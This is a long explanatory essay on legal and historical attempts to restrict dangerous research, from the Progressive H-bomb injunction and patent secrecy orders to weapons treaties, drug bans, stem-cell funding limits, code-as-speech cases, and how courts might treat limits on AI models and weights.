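Judge Robert Warren temporarily blocked the article the next day and granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March. He acknowledged in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) that the injunction was, as far as the court knew, the first of its kind against a publication in American history. Such an order is a prior restraint, which US courts presume to be unconstitutional.

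The magazine's main defence was that the information was already public. Warren read statements from experts on both sides and disagreed. Hans Bethe, a leading physicist of the wartime bomb project, said in one of them that the article described the essential design of a hydrogen bomb, which the public literature did not. Warren accepted that some of the pieces were public but thought Morland had added something by choosing the right ones and putting them together.

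Warren didn't think the article would let anyone build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, since that takes a large industry and many skilled people. He worried that it could save a medium-sized country time by steering it away from designs that don't work. Only five countries had the bomb, 26 years after the first American one by Warren's count, so the remaining secrets presumably had some value.

The magazine relied on the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren said that case was different because the documents were historical, the government had shown little harm beyond embarrassment, and no specific statute had covered them. He held that the Atomic Energy Act did cover Morland's article, because he read its ban on communicating Restricted Data as including publication in a magazine.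 He also saw no reason why voters needed technical details to debate nuclear policy.

Warren decided the case by comparing the possible mistakes. Wrongly allowing the article could lead to nuclear war, which would be irreversible, whereas a later court could restore any freedom of speech the magazine lost if he wrongly stopped it.

This argument is weaker than it looks because it weighs a certain loss of freedom against the worst possible outcome without accounting for how likely that outcome is. A judge could use it to suppress almost anything with a remote connection to nuclear war. Warren's point about Morland's skill also supports the other side, because if a freelance writer could find the answer in a few months, the physicists of a country that wanted the bomb could probably find it too.

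Warren was reluctant to issue the injunction, and before doing so he offered to appoint five mediators, including two weapons scientists and two people from the media, to negotiate over the deleted passages. The Federation of American Scientists had urged an out-of-court settlement, but the two sides did not agree to mediation.

### How the government lost the secret

Other people soon found the same information. In May a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union discovered a detailed weapons report, which officials had declassified by mistake, on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to Senator John Glenn, listing published sources that revealed the secret. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* reports that the department classified their letter and that seven newspapers then printed it. When the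 magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction, his opinion was classified, and the defendants were not allowed to read it.

Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who collected information about nuclear weapons, then described the design in a letter to Senator Charles Percy. A small Madison newspaper published the letter on 16 September 1979, and others threatened to do the same. The government dropped its case the next day. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) on 1 October without an opinion. *The Progressive* published Morland's article in its November issue.

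Morland could not have been sure that the design was right, and the magazine had asked the department to check it. The lawsuit had already largely confirmed the design through Bethe's public statement. For that reason, today's rule against commenting on leaks would make sense even to someone who thought the injunction was a mistake.

Because the government dropped the case, no appeals court decided whether the born-secret doctrine is constitutional. Warren's ruling doesn't bind other judges, and he also held that the danger would have justified an injunction even without the Act. A physicist who wanted to publish a privately invented weapon design today still couldn't be sure whether doing so was legal.

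### When a patent application becomes secret

A different law, the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, lets the government keep private inventions secret in any field of technology. The Patent Office looks for applications that might matter to national security and shows them to defence agencies. If an agency concludes that publication would harm national security, the Patent Office must issue a secrecy order and withhold the patent. The agency doesn't need to have paid for the invention or own any part of it.

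Suppose an engineer working in a garage applies to patent a new radar-absorbing paint and receives a secrecy order. The engineer may keep working on the paint, but needs permission to describe it to anyone who doesn't already know about it or to seek a patent abroad. A wilful breach can bring up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine, and the engineer can lose any right to the patent. The order lasts a year, but the government can renew it indefinitely. The engineer can appeal to the Commerce Secretary.

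The Act lets the engineer claim compensation for losses caused by the order and for any government use of the paint, provided the paint would otherwise have qualified for a patent. An engineer who thinks the agency's offer is too low can take up to three-quarters of it and sue for the rest. But it is hard to prove what the paint would have earned, because the order prevented the engineer from showing it to customers. Few inventors are known to have received much.

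Public protest has sometimes worked better. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received a secrecy order after applying to patent an encryption device. The university objected publicly, and the government lifted the order within about two months. The government took about six months to lift the order on a voice scrambler designed by private inventors in Seattle.

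The number of secrecy orders in force passed 6,000 in 2022, up from about 5,000 fifteen years earlier. Most new orders concern inventions that the government paid for or has some claim to, so it has silenced far fewer private inventors than the total suggests.

Patent secrecy is much easier to avoid than the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, because it applies only when someone files a patent application. If the engineer published the formula in a journal instead, the Patent Office would have nothing to make secret, although export controls might still apply. The law therefore mainly affects inventors who want to make money from their work. Nuclear weapons are again an exception. The Atomic Energy Act forbids patents on inventions that are useful only in atomic weapons, and publishing such an invention could still be a crime.

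### The physicists who kept quiet first

Scientists started nuclear secrecy before any of these laws existed. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), which considers the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for classifying AI research, quotes a talk by the physicist Enrico Fermi that *Physics Today* printed in 1955, after his death. Fermi said that physicists, not generals or security officers, had introduced secrecy, and that Leo Szilard was the person most responsible.

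Soon after nuclear fission was discovered in December 1938, Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, realised that it might make a bomb possible. In early 1939 he asked other physicists to stop publishing results that could help Germany. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris refused, and in April it reported that each fission releases several neutrons, enough in principle to keep a chain reaction going. Within days, physicists in Germany wrote to officials about the military uses of uranium.

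The second attempt went better. Szilard held back a paper in February 1940, and later that year the physicist Gregory Breit organised a committee that reviewed uranium papers for American journals and asked authors to delay the sensitive ones. Journals could record the date a paper arrived and print the paper after the war, so authors kept the credit for their discoveries, which is one of the main reasons scientists publish quickly. The system still had gaps, and in June 1940 the *Physical Review* published the discovery of neptunium, an element that decays into plutonium. British scientists complained.

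The most important result that physicists withheld was probably a measurement of how readily graphite absorbs neutrons. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing too many. In 1940 Fermi's group at Columbia University found that pure graphite absorbs few enough to work. Szilard pressed to keep the figure secret, and Fermi reluctantly agreed. The first reactor, which Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942, used graphite.

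German scientists made a similar measurement but got the wrong result, apparently because their graphite was impure. They turned instead to heavy water, a rare form of water that they had to get from a plant in Norway, and they never had enough. Arvin Quist, a historian of classification whom Mark and Scher quote, thinks the German programme might have gone very differently if its scientists had seen the American figure.

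That may overstate what secrecy achieved. Some German researchers suspected that impurities had spoiled the measurement, and the army seems to have preferred heavy water partly because very pure graphite looked too expensive. Germany also never gave its project nearly as many resources as the United States gave its own. An American paper might have changed the army's mind about graphite, but Germany would still have lacked the factories to build a bomb. But the physicists lost very little by delaying publication, and in 1940 they could not have known how far Germany would get.

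Their silence had one unintended effect. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov looked through American and British journals and found that papers on fission had almost disappeared. He concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to urge that the Soviet Union build one too.

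## Do such restrictions work, and what do they cost science?

Historians still disagree about whether American physicists delayed a German bomb by withholding their findings about graphite. Most research restrictions are just as hard to evaluate, partly because people confuse whether a restriction made the dangerous activity rarer with how much legitimate research scientists gave up. Both matter, but one is a poor guide to the other, since a law can prevent a lot of legitimate research without making anyone safer.

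There is better evidence on how these restrictions harm science than on whether they work. Economists can count legitimate scientists' papers and patents, but people who make weapons or illegal drugs try not to leave records, so the evidence on effectiveness is mostly case histories.

### Why is success so hard to measure?

When a law is meant to prevent a rare catastrophe, years without one are weak evidence that the law works. Suppose that, with no law, some kind of experiment had a 1% chance each year of starting a pandemic. The chance of going twenty years without such a pandemic would be 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. If a law halved the annual risk, that chance would rise to 0.995²⁰, or about 90%. Twenty pandemic-free years would therefore be nearly as likely without the law as with it, even though halving the risk would be very valuable.

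Governments also tend to ban things while they are still very difficult to do. Many countries banned the cloning of human babies after Scottish scientists announced Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997, and nobody is known to have cloned a person since. But the United States has no federal ban, and nobody seems to have done it there either. In 2018, a Chinese team implanted 79 embryos to produce the first two monkeys cloned by Dolly's method. The laws may have deterred some people, but the difficulty of cloning could be enough to explain why nobody is known to have cloned a person.

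It is also hard to tell whether a ban works because governments are more willing to give up things they don't want. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, three years before the Biological Weapons Convention, partly because his advisers thought the weapons unreliable and the country already had nuclear ones. American compliance with the treaty is therefore weak evidence that it restrained anyone.

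### Weapons treaties with and without inspectors

The Soviet Union helped write the Biological Weapons Convention, signed it in 1972, and then greatly expanded its own biological weapons programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially made vaccines and medicines. Estimates put the whole programme's peak workforce as high as about 60,000. They worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox, among other diseases, and tried to make bacteria resistant to several antibiotics at once.

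In April 1979, anthrax spores leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious, but the Convention did not provide for inspections. They learned the scale of the Soviet weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the Biopreparat institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992. Scientists then mapped where the Sverdlovsk victims had lived and worked, and found that most had been in a narrow zone downwind of the laboratory.

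The treaty failed to stop the largest biological weapons programme in history. It may still have discouraged smaller countries from starting programmes of their own, but nobody knows how many would have tried without it.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a much better record. Eight countries declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, and international inspectors verified that the countries destroyed all of it. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in July 2023, eleven years after the final deadline.

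The Chemical Weapons Convention's destruction figures cover only the stocks that governments declared. Syria joined the convention in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons, but international investigators held its government responsible for a sarin attack that killed more than 80 people in April 2017. In March 2018, less than six months after Russia finished destroying its declared stock, somebody poisoned the former spy Sergei Skripal in England with Novichok, a nerve agent developed by Soviet chemists. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it.

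This success is also weak evidence about whether restricting research works. Inspectors can weigh a tonne of mustard gas, but they can't easily check what a chemist is trying to make in an ordinary laboratory. Some of the governments that held these weapons also wanted to get rid of them anyway. In 1985, eight years before the treaty opened for signature, Congress ordered the US Army to destroy most of its ageing stock.

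### Banned drugs and their replacements

Drug law has the opposite problem, because traffickers have customers and can sell them drugs that the law doesn't cover. By the end of 2009, governments had reported to the United Nations 166 "new psychoactive substances", meaning drugs of abuse that the UN treaties did not cover. By mid-2012 the count was 251, more than the 234 drugs that the treaties covered, and by early 2024 it had passed 1,200. These counts exaggerate the growth somewhat, since more countries now report and their laboratories are better at identifying unfamiliar molecules. A drug that killed thousands also counts the same as one that police found once.

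The evidence on fentanyl is clearer. After the United States banned fentanyl's chemical relatives as a class in February 2018, US law enforcement agencies encountered them about 90% less often in 2018 and 2019 than in the two years before. By that measure, the class ban worked very well, and better than banning them one at a time.

However, deaths involving synthetic opioids rose from about 28,000 in 2017 to about 74,000 in 2022, mostly from fentanyl itself, which was already illegal to sell before the class ban. They then fell to about 48,000 in 2024. The ban was in force throughout the rise and the fall, so it probably wasn't the main cause of either.

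Chemists have also moved outside the class to nitazenes, opioids that a Swiss company developed in the 1950s and never sold as medicines. Some are stronger than fentanyl, and their structure differs enough that the definition of fentanyl-related substances does not cover them. Six of the seven new synthetic opioids that European countries reported in 2023 were nitazenes. A ban can therefore stop the use of every molecule it covers and still leave users with drugs that are at least as dangerous.

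### The pause that ended at Asilomar

In July 1974 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried about putting genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance into bacteria that didn't already have them, and about joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could multiply in bacteria. No law backed the request. In February 1975 about 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the work could restart with precautions matched to the risk. The US National Institutes of Health turned the precautions into rules for its grant holders in 1976.

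Soviet scientists carried out recombinant DNA experiments during the pause, but Western scientists seem to have kept to it. It was easy to keep to because it lasted only about eight months, few laboratories could do the experiments, and leading scientists in the field had asked for it. Compliance got harder once the rules were permanent and teams were competing. In 1977 a team in San Francisco trying to clone the rat insulin gene used a carrier molecule before NIH had certified it, and later destroyed the clones.

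NIH began relaxing its rules in the late 1970s because the experiments were turning out much less dangerous than scientists had feared. The pause may have prevented nothing, but it was a sensible precaution given what people knew in 1974, and it set research back very little.

The Asilomar meeting also did nothing about deliberate misuse, which the organisers left off the agenda. Soviet scientists attended while their government was building Biopreparat, partly to use the same techniques in weapons.

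### What drug and pathogen researchers lost

In 2013 the psychiatrist David Nutt and his colleagues Leslie King and David Nichols made the most sweeping claim about harm to science, arguing that Schedule I controls had almost ended research on psychedelic drugs. Between the 1950s and the mid-1960s, doctors published more than 1,000 clinical papers on psychotherapy with LSD, covering about 40,000 patients. After the bans, hardly any appeared for decades. By 2013, only three of Britain's several thousand hospitals held a licence for Schedule 1 drugs, and getting one took about a year. Nutt received a quote of at least £100,000 for 100 doses of psilocybin, and could not start a publicly funded depression trial because no supplier could make the drug to the required standard. The trial eventually went ahead and reported results for 12 patients in 2016.

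These facts show that the rules were a serious obstacle, but not how much research they prevented. Nutt and his colleagues, who wanted the law changed, wrote a review that had no comparison group and relied partly on personal experience. LSD research also had other troubles in the 1960s. Congress began to require proof that medicines worked, the main manufacturer stopped supplying the drug, and many of the early trials had been poorly designed. Research has since revived even though the drugs are still in Schedule I, so money and scientific fashion must matter too.

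The three also knew of no case in which a significant amount of a research drug had ended up in recreational use. That could mean that the locks and inspections work, or that few people would try to steal a few milligrams from a laboratory even without them.

The select agent laws are a better subject for study because they took effect at a known time and covered only some organisms. *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2010) compared papers on anthrax bacteria and Ebola virus with papers on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common hospital bacterium that the laws did not cover. After 2002, more scientists published on both restricted organisms and more institutions worked together, probably because the anthrax letters had led Congress to spend heavily on biodefence.

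The cost appeared in what the money bought:

| Organism | Papers per $1 million before the laws | Papers per $1 million after |
|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacteria | 17 | 3 |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 |
| *Klebsiella* (comparison) | 26 | 17 |

Anthrax papers became 5.7 times as expensive and Ebola papers 2.3 times as expensive. *Klebsiella* papers also became about 1.5 times as expensive, without any new law. If anthrax and Ebola papers would have had that same increase without the laws, the laws multiplied the cost of an anthrax paper by about 3.7 and of an Ebola paper by only about 1.5.

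Dias and colleagues call their figures "soft", and even the adjusted ones are probably too high, because a sudden increase in funding usually produces less research per dollar and some of this money presumably paid for secure laboratories that would be useful for years. The study also found that scientists entered and left the restricted fields more quickly than before, which did not happen in research on *Klebsiella*.

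Some of the lost research might have made people safer. *Pathogen Security* describes an argument by the microbiologists Arturo Casadevall and David Relman that the rules could hold back work on vaccines and treatments and so leave society more vulnerable to an attack. The number of papers grew, which is evidence against the strongest version of this worry, but the same money might have produced far more research without the rules.

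### How scientists got round the stem-cell limits

In August 2001 President Bush allowed federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, but only on cell lines that already existed. Scientists could still use private or state money for new lines. Many had expected more generous rules, so they saw this as a restriction, although no earlier administration had paid for such work.

Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, used citations to estimate the policy's effect. They separately counted the papers by American and foreign authors that cited 16 important stem-cell papers from before the policy. They did the same for 51 papers on RNA interference, a way of switching genes off. Research on it also began to grow rapidly in 1998, but the policy did not affect it. If American work fell behind foreign work in stem cells but not in RNA interference, the policy was a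 plausible cause.

American follow-on stem-cell research was 59% below the expected level in 2002 and 2003, and 29% below it from 2004 to 2007. By 2007 the gap was no longer detectable. The top 25 American universities recovered almost completely, while other institutions recovered only partly. Harvard, for example, had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006 and kept its stem-cell work physically separate from anything federally funded. Papers Americans wrote with foreign colleagues dipped in 2001 and then showed no loss.

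The timing doesn't quite fit this explanation. American output had already fallen by about half in 2001, but Bush announced the policy only that August, and papers take months to appear. Furman and colleagues attribute the early drop to uncertainty after the 2000 election, which is plausible but hard to test. When they compared embryonic work with other kinds of stem-cell research, they found a clear American loss only in 2002 and 2003. They argue that this comparison is misleading because scientists who left embryonic work may have moved into those other fields. Their method also misses new lines of research that don't build on the 16 original papers.

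State money helped too, though most of it came after the recovery had begun. California voted in 2004 to spend $3 billion over ten years on stem-cell research. *The Effect of Targeted Increases in Science Funding* finds that California produced 20% more stem-cell papers than a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of other places chosen to resemble the state before the vote. The comparison is imperfect because no mix of other places is really like California, which already had an unusually strong biotechnology industry.

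This result is discouraging for anyone who wanted to stop the destruction of embryos. Private donors, California and foreign partners paid for work that the federal government wouldn't fund, and less famous American universities bore most of the lasting losses.

### Secret patents in the Second World War

Between 1940 and 1945 the US Patent Office issued secrecy orders on about 11,200 patent applications, roughly one in 25. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used these orders to study both the benefits and the costs of secrecy. Very few researchers have studied both for the same policy.

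To test whether the orders kept technology hidden, Gross identified 1,143 word stems that first appeared in the title of a patent filed during the war, nearly 100 of them in secret patents. Until 1945, words from secret patents were no more common in other patents and in books than words from ordinary patents. Then the government lifted most of the orders, and use of the words from secret patents jumped. Words from applications that officials had reviewed but left public showed no such jump in books, which makes it less likely that the end of the war alone explains the change. But a word count can't show whether enemy engineers already had the technology or had learned about it from spies. The government also classified much of its own research, so the orders weren't the only reason technology stayed hidden.

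The cost was harder to measure because officials had kept the more important inventions secret, and other inventors would have cited those more anyway. Gross therefore compared secret patents filed in 1940, which could stay secret for five years, with those filed in 1945, which were secret for only months. After allowing for the year and the type of technology, the 1945 patents were nearly 15% more likely to receive a later citation. The difference was greatest in citations from inventions filed three or four years later and then faded, so secrecy seems to have delayed follow-on work without permanently suppressing the ideas.

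The loss appeared only among inventors without war research contracts. Contractors could ask for permission to share a secret invention with other trusted firms, and Gross found no effect on citations to their patents. Companies that had no contracts and received many secrecy orders also tended to stop patenting in the affected fields until at least 1960. Secrecy may have kept products off the market as well. Almost none of the new chemical terms from secret patents appeared in Du Pont's 1944 and 1946 catalogues.

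The main weakness is that the Patent Office did not print citations until 1947, so the record misses the earliest follow-on inventions. A company that stopped patenting may also have kept inventing in secret.

### Research ties between the United States and China

Recent studies have looked at a milder kind of pressure. In 2018 NIH began investigating scientists who had not disclosed foreign ties, and the US Justice Department started the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that it ended in 2022. Both made it riskier to work with Chinese colleagues, without making it illegal.

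*The Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2022) compared American scientists who had worked with people in China to Americans who had collaborators in other foreign countries. The sample covered more than 113,000 scientists from 2015 to 2021. According to SCCEI's *What Is the Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science?*, the scientists with Chinese ties published 1.9% fewer papers, and citations to their work fell by 7.1%. The pandemic complicates the comparison, since China closed its borders for longer than most countries.

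Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2025) estimate that the China Initiative also cut yearly citations by 6% for Chinese researchers with past American collaborators, compared with those who had European ones. In an earlier draft, they estimated a 13% loss, so the size of the effect evidently depends on how one measures it.

*Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) used more than 800,000 résumés, along with publication records, to study the general worsening of relations between the United States and China. Scientists in China cited American research much less but published as many papers on average as before, according to a finding quoted in the South China Morning Post. Ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States became 2 to 6% less productive. If American officials wanted to slow Chinese science, this is close to the opposite of what they intended. It doesn't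 necessarily contradict the result of Aghion and colleagues, because researchers can publish as many papers as before while producing less influential ones. The study didn't isolate any single policy, so the whole effect can't be attributed to one.

Patents offer some evidence on formal technology restrictions. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) reports that American patent filings in China fell by 12 to 40% in the restricted fields, compared with other fields, while filings there by Chinese inventors and other foreigners did not fall significantly. The restrictions therefore seem to have reduced American activity in China without much visible effect on anyone else's. But companies file patents where they expect to sell things, so a company that has lost its Chinese customers will file less there whether or not its knowledge still reaches China.

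Joint papers are no better as a measure of security. *The Securitization of Science* (2026) points out that co-authorship reflects policy only indirectly and after a publication delay. A fall in joint papers could mean that a dangerous transfer stopped, or that two cancer researchers gave up on a collaboration because of the paperwork. China also has its own restrictions, including a 2021 data security law, and these studies do not isolate their effects.

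### Which features go with better results?

Restrictions seem to work better when they cover something physical that outsiders can inspect. The main evidence is the contrast between the two weapons treaties. Restrictions also seem to work better when the people they bind agree with them. Western molecular biologists seem to have kept to a pause their own leaders had proposed, while stem-cell researchers who disagreed with the 2001 policy found other funding. A ban works poorly when a close substitute exists and customers will pay for it, as with synthetic opioids.

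Restrictions seem to harm science less when they are short and narrow, as the recombinant DNA pause was, and when trusted people can still share their work. The best evidence for the value of sharing comes from the wartime contractors Gross studied, because they faced the same secrecy orders as everyone else. But they also had the government as a customer, which could explain the result instead.

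All of this evidence is weak. There are only a handful of cases, they are famous partly because they turned out so well or so badly, and each has several features that could explain its outcome. The recombinant DNA pause was popular, but it was also brief and covered experiments that hardly anyone could do. The chemical treaty had inspectors, came into force after the Cold War, and dealt with weapons that some of their owners no longer wanted. Governments are more willing to accept inspectors when they already intend to comply, so inspections may contribute less to compliance than they appear to.

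## Can a government constitutionally forbid research?

In the United States, the main constitutional obstacle to restricting research is the First Amendment, which forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech" and doesn't mention experiments. Courts generally treat experiments as conduct, which the government may regulate for safety, and publishing or teaching the results as speech, which it mostly may not restrict. For example, Congress can imprison a virologist for keeping smallpox, but it would struggle to defend a law against lecturing on how smallpox spreads.

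US drug law and the select agent rules raise few free speech problems because they concern what scientists do or possess, whereas nuclear secrecy raises many because it restricts what people may say. Software is harder to classify because a program is both a text that programmers read and discuss and a tool that does something when run.

### Is there a right to do research?

The Supreme Court has never squarely decided whether a government can constitutionally forbid research, as *Democracy, individual rights and the regulation of science* points out. The classic argument for a right to research comes from Robertson (1978), in *Scientist's Right to Research*. The First Amendment protects scientists who publish their findings, but a government could suppress a finding by banning the experiment that would produce it. Robertson concluded that the protection has to cover research too, as a necessary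 step towards speech. Under this argument, the government could still regulate a scientist's methods to protect people from harm, but it could not stop an experiment because it feared what people would learn.

This distinction is hard to apply to dangerous research, because officials often fear both the experiment and the knowledge it produces. A flu virus that spreads more easily might escape from the laboratory, and the published method might help a terrorist. A government could defend a ban by pointing to the risk of escape, whatever its real motive.

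Critics also think the argument would protect too much, since people could describe nearly anything they do as preparation for saying something. In *Zemel v. Rusk* (1965), the Supreme Court let the State Department refuse an American's request to visit Cuba to learn about conditions there. It held that the right to speak and publish does not include an unlimited right to gather information.

The law professor Barry McDonald concludes that the First Amendment protects scientific expression but not research as such. McDonald quotes Cass Sunstein's description of this area of law as "ill-developed". Keane also favours limited protection in *The Case Against Blanket First Amendment Protection of Scientific Research*, and describes how California voters in 2004 both funded stem-cell research and added a right to conduct it to the state constitution. Voters evidently didn't want to rely on the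 federal constitution, though a state right can't override a federal ban.

McDonald's view seems closest to what courts would do, and it leaves some research well protected. A sociologist's interviews are speech, and a mathematician's calculations are hardly different from thinking. The claim to constitutional protection gets weaker as an experiment becomes more likely to physically affect other people.

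The government has more freedom to restrict research that it funds. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court let the government fund family planning clinics on condition that the funded projects did not give abortion counselling. But in 2013 the Court stopped it from requiring health charities to adopt an official position on prostitution in return for grants. The 2026 refusal to fund dangerous gain-of-function research is therefore probably constitutional. A rule that cut off a scientist's grants because of a privately funded paper would be much more vulnerable to a constitutional challenge.

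### When encryption software was a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s the State Department controlled most encryption software under the ITAR, the export rules for weapons. US intelligence agencies intercepted foreign communications, and officials feared that good encryption would make the messages of foreign armies and terrorists unreadable.

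Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, noticed that the rules controlled encryption programs but not one-way hash functions, which turn data into a short scrambled summary that nobody can feasibly reverse. He wrote Snuffle, a program that could turn such a function into an encryption system, partly to show that the distinction was absurd. The program filled less than four printed pages and couldn't encrypt anything until someone added a hash function. Bernstein asked the State Department whether he could publish it, along with a paper and instructions in English. The department said he needed an arms export licence for all three. In 1995, after he sued, it decided the paper was exempt.

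Judge Marilyn Hall Patel, of the federal district court in San Francisco, ruled in April 1996 that the source code of Bernstein's encryption program, Snuffle, was speech. In December she held that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint because they could stop speech before publication. By then President Clinton had moved to transfer control of non-military encryption exports to the Commerce Department, but the new rules were not much better for Bernstein. They exempted code printed in a book but not the same code on a floppy disk. They also denied encryption software the usual exemptions for published material and fundamental research. Patel struck down the new rules in 1997.

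In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the Ninth Circuit upheld that decision by two votes to one. The majority distinguished source code, which people write and read, from object code, the ones and zeros that a computer executes. It found that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that it was regulating only what the code did, but the majority replied that the code's useful function did not remove its protection as speech.

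The licensing system failed mainly because it gave officials so much discretion. They could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export was inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide or refer the application to the President, who had no deadline, and applicants could not challenge a refusal in court. Judge Thomas Nelson, dissenting, thought that code is more like a tool than speech, because most people who obtain encryption software want to use it rather than read it. He would have let Bernstein argue only that the rules were unconstitutional as applied to Bernstein himself.

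The victory lasted less than five months. In September 1999 a majority of the Ninth Circuit's active judges voted to rehear the case, and the order, also titled *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), withdrew the earlier opinion. In January 2000, before the rehearing, the government relaxed its rules to let people publish most encryption source code online if they notified officials. The court sent the case back to Patel that April. Bernstein also challenged the looser rules unsuccessfully, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*.

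Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on the website for his course on computers and the law. Officials told him in 1997 that four of his five programs needed an export licence, and that he could export a printed chapter of his textbook but might need a licence for the electronic version. The Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* (2000) held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The judges compared source code to a musical score, which most people also can't read. They said that national security could still justify restrictions if the government showed that the harms were real, and they sent the case back to the lower court for a decision on the new export rules.

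### What the encryption cases left undecided

These cases settled less than the slogan "code is speech" suggests. The Ninth Circuit's opinion is not binding, and the Sixth Circuit never decided whether the export rules were constitutional. Its ruling on source code binds federal courts in only four states. A programmer can also lose even when the First Amendment protects the code. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was partly speech, but upheld a ban on distributing it because the ban targeted what the program did.

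The newest appeals court ruling is less favorable to programmers. The company Defense Distributed publishes files for making guns with a 3D printer. In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to give such files to anyone in the state who isn't a licensed manufacturer. In February 2026 the Third Circuit held in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* that the First Amendment covers code only when the particular use of it expresses something. To decide that, a court has to ask what kind of code it is, who is communicating with whom, and for what purpose.

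The Third Circuit rejected the comparison with a musical score because a score has no purely functional use. It also pointed out that a blanket right to distribute code would protect ransomware. The judges added that robbing a bank isn't speech just because it can teach someone how to rob one. Defense Distributed lost because it had not explained what its files communicated, even after the lower court invited it to.

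*Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) calls the test a "new obstacle" for Defense Distributed, while Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) says the test improves other technology companies' chances of winning protection for code. In its petition to the Supreme Court, Defense Distributed (2026) argues that the appeals courts now disagree about when the First Amendment covers code. The docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026) shows that New Jersey filed its opposition on 25 November. At the start of December, the justices had not said whether they would take the case.

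### When can the government stop a publication?

Suppose a paper is clearly speech and the government wants to block its publication. *Near v. Minnesota* (1931) concerned a state law that let judges shut down "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspapers. Minnesota had used it against a Minneapolis weekly that accused officials of protecting gangsters. The Supreme Court struck the law down and said that the main purpose of press freedom is to prevent censorship before publication. It allowed a few exceptions, such as stopping a newspaper from publishing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime.

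Six of the nine justices refused to make such an exception for the Pentagon Papers in 1971. Their brief joint opinion held that the government had not met its heavy burden of justification. The best-known test comes from a separate opinion by Justice Potter Stewart, which only one other justice joined. Stewart would have required proof that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people. Justice William Brennan would have required proof of a harm even closer to the troopship example.

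Lower courts often use Stewart's test, as the judge did in the *Progressive* case, but it is less firmly established than its fame suggests. It also applies only to stopping publication in advance. Justice Byron White, who joined Stewart's opinion, wrote that he might uphold criminal convictions after publication even on facts that would not justify an order blocking publication.

People who have promised secrecy have weaker rights. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Court made a former CIA officer surrender the profits from a book because he had published it without the agency review he had agreed to. A government can therefore restrict researchers who work for it or hold its security clearances much more easily than it can restrict outsiders.

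Courts apply different tests to different kinds of restriction:

| Restriction | What the government generally has to show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safety rule for experiments | A rational link to a legitimate purpose | Locks on a pathogen laboratory |
| Rule aimed at conduct that also burdens speech | An important purpose, without restricting much more speech than necessary ("intermediate scrutiny") | The ban on DVD-unlocking software |
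| Rule that targets what speech says | A compelling purpose and narrow wording ("strict scrutiny") | A ban on publishing instructions for a weapon |
| Licence required before speaking | Clear criteria, a quick decision and access to a court | Encryption export licences, which failed |
| Order stopping a publication | Something close to certain, immediate and irreparable harm | The attempt to block the Pentagon Papers |

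The requirements for licences come largely from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which a cinema owner challenged a state board whose approval every film needed.

### Would limits on AI research survive in court?

Mark and Scher use these precedents to predict how courts would treat a licensing system for powerful AI models and a law classifying dangerous AI research as secret. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for governments to halt the development of superintelligence. The paper is partly advice on writing laws that courts would uphold.

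Mark and Scher expect courts to protect the algorithms that train and run AI models, because engineers write them in readable languages such as Python, discuss them with colleagues and study them in graduate courses. Mark and Scher argue that model weights probably lack this protection, because a model can have trillions of these numbers, nobody discusses them one by one, and they work as instructions to a machine. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, draws the same contrast between weights and source code.

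Part of this argument rests on Mark and Scher's mistaken claim that the Ninth Circuit refused to protect object code, to which they compare weights. The court expressed no opinion on object code because Snuffle involved none. The Second Circuit was willing to protect object code when one programmer uses it to communicate with another. The conclusion about weights may still be right, but no precedent settles it.

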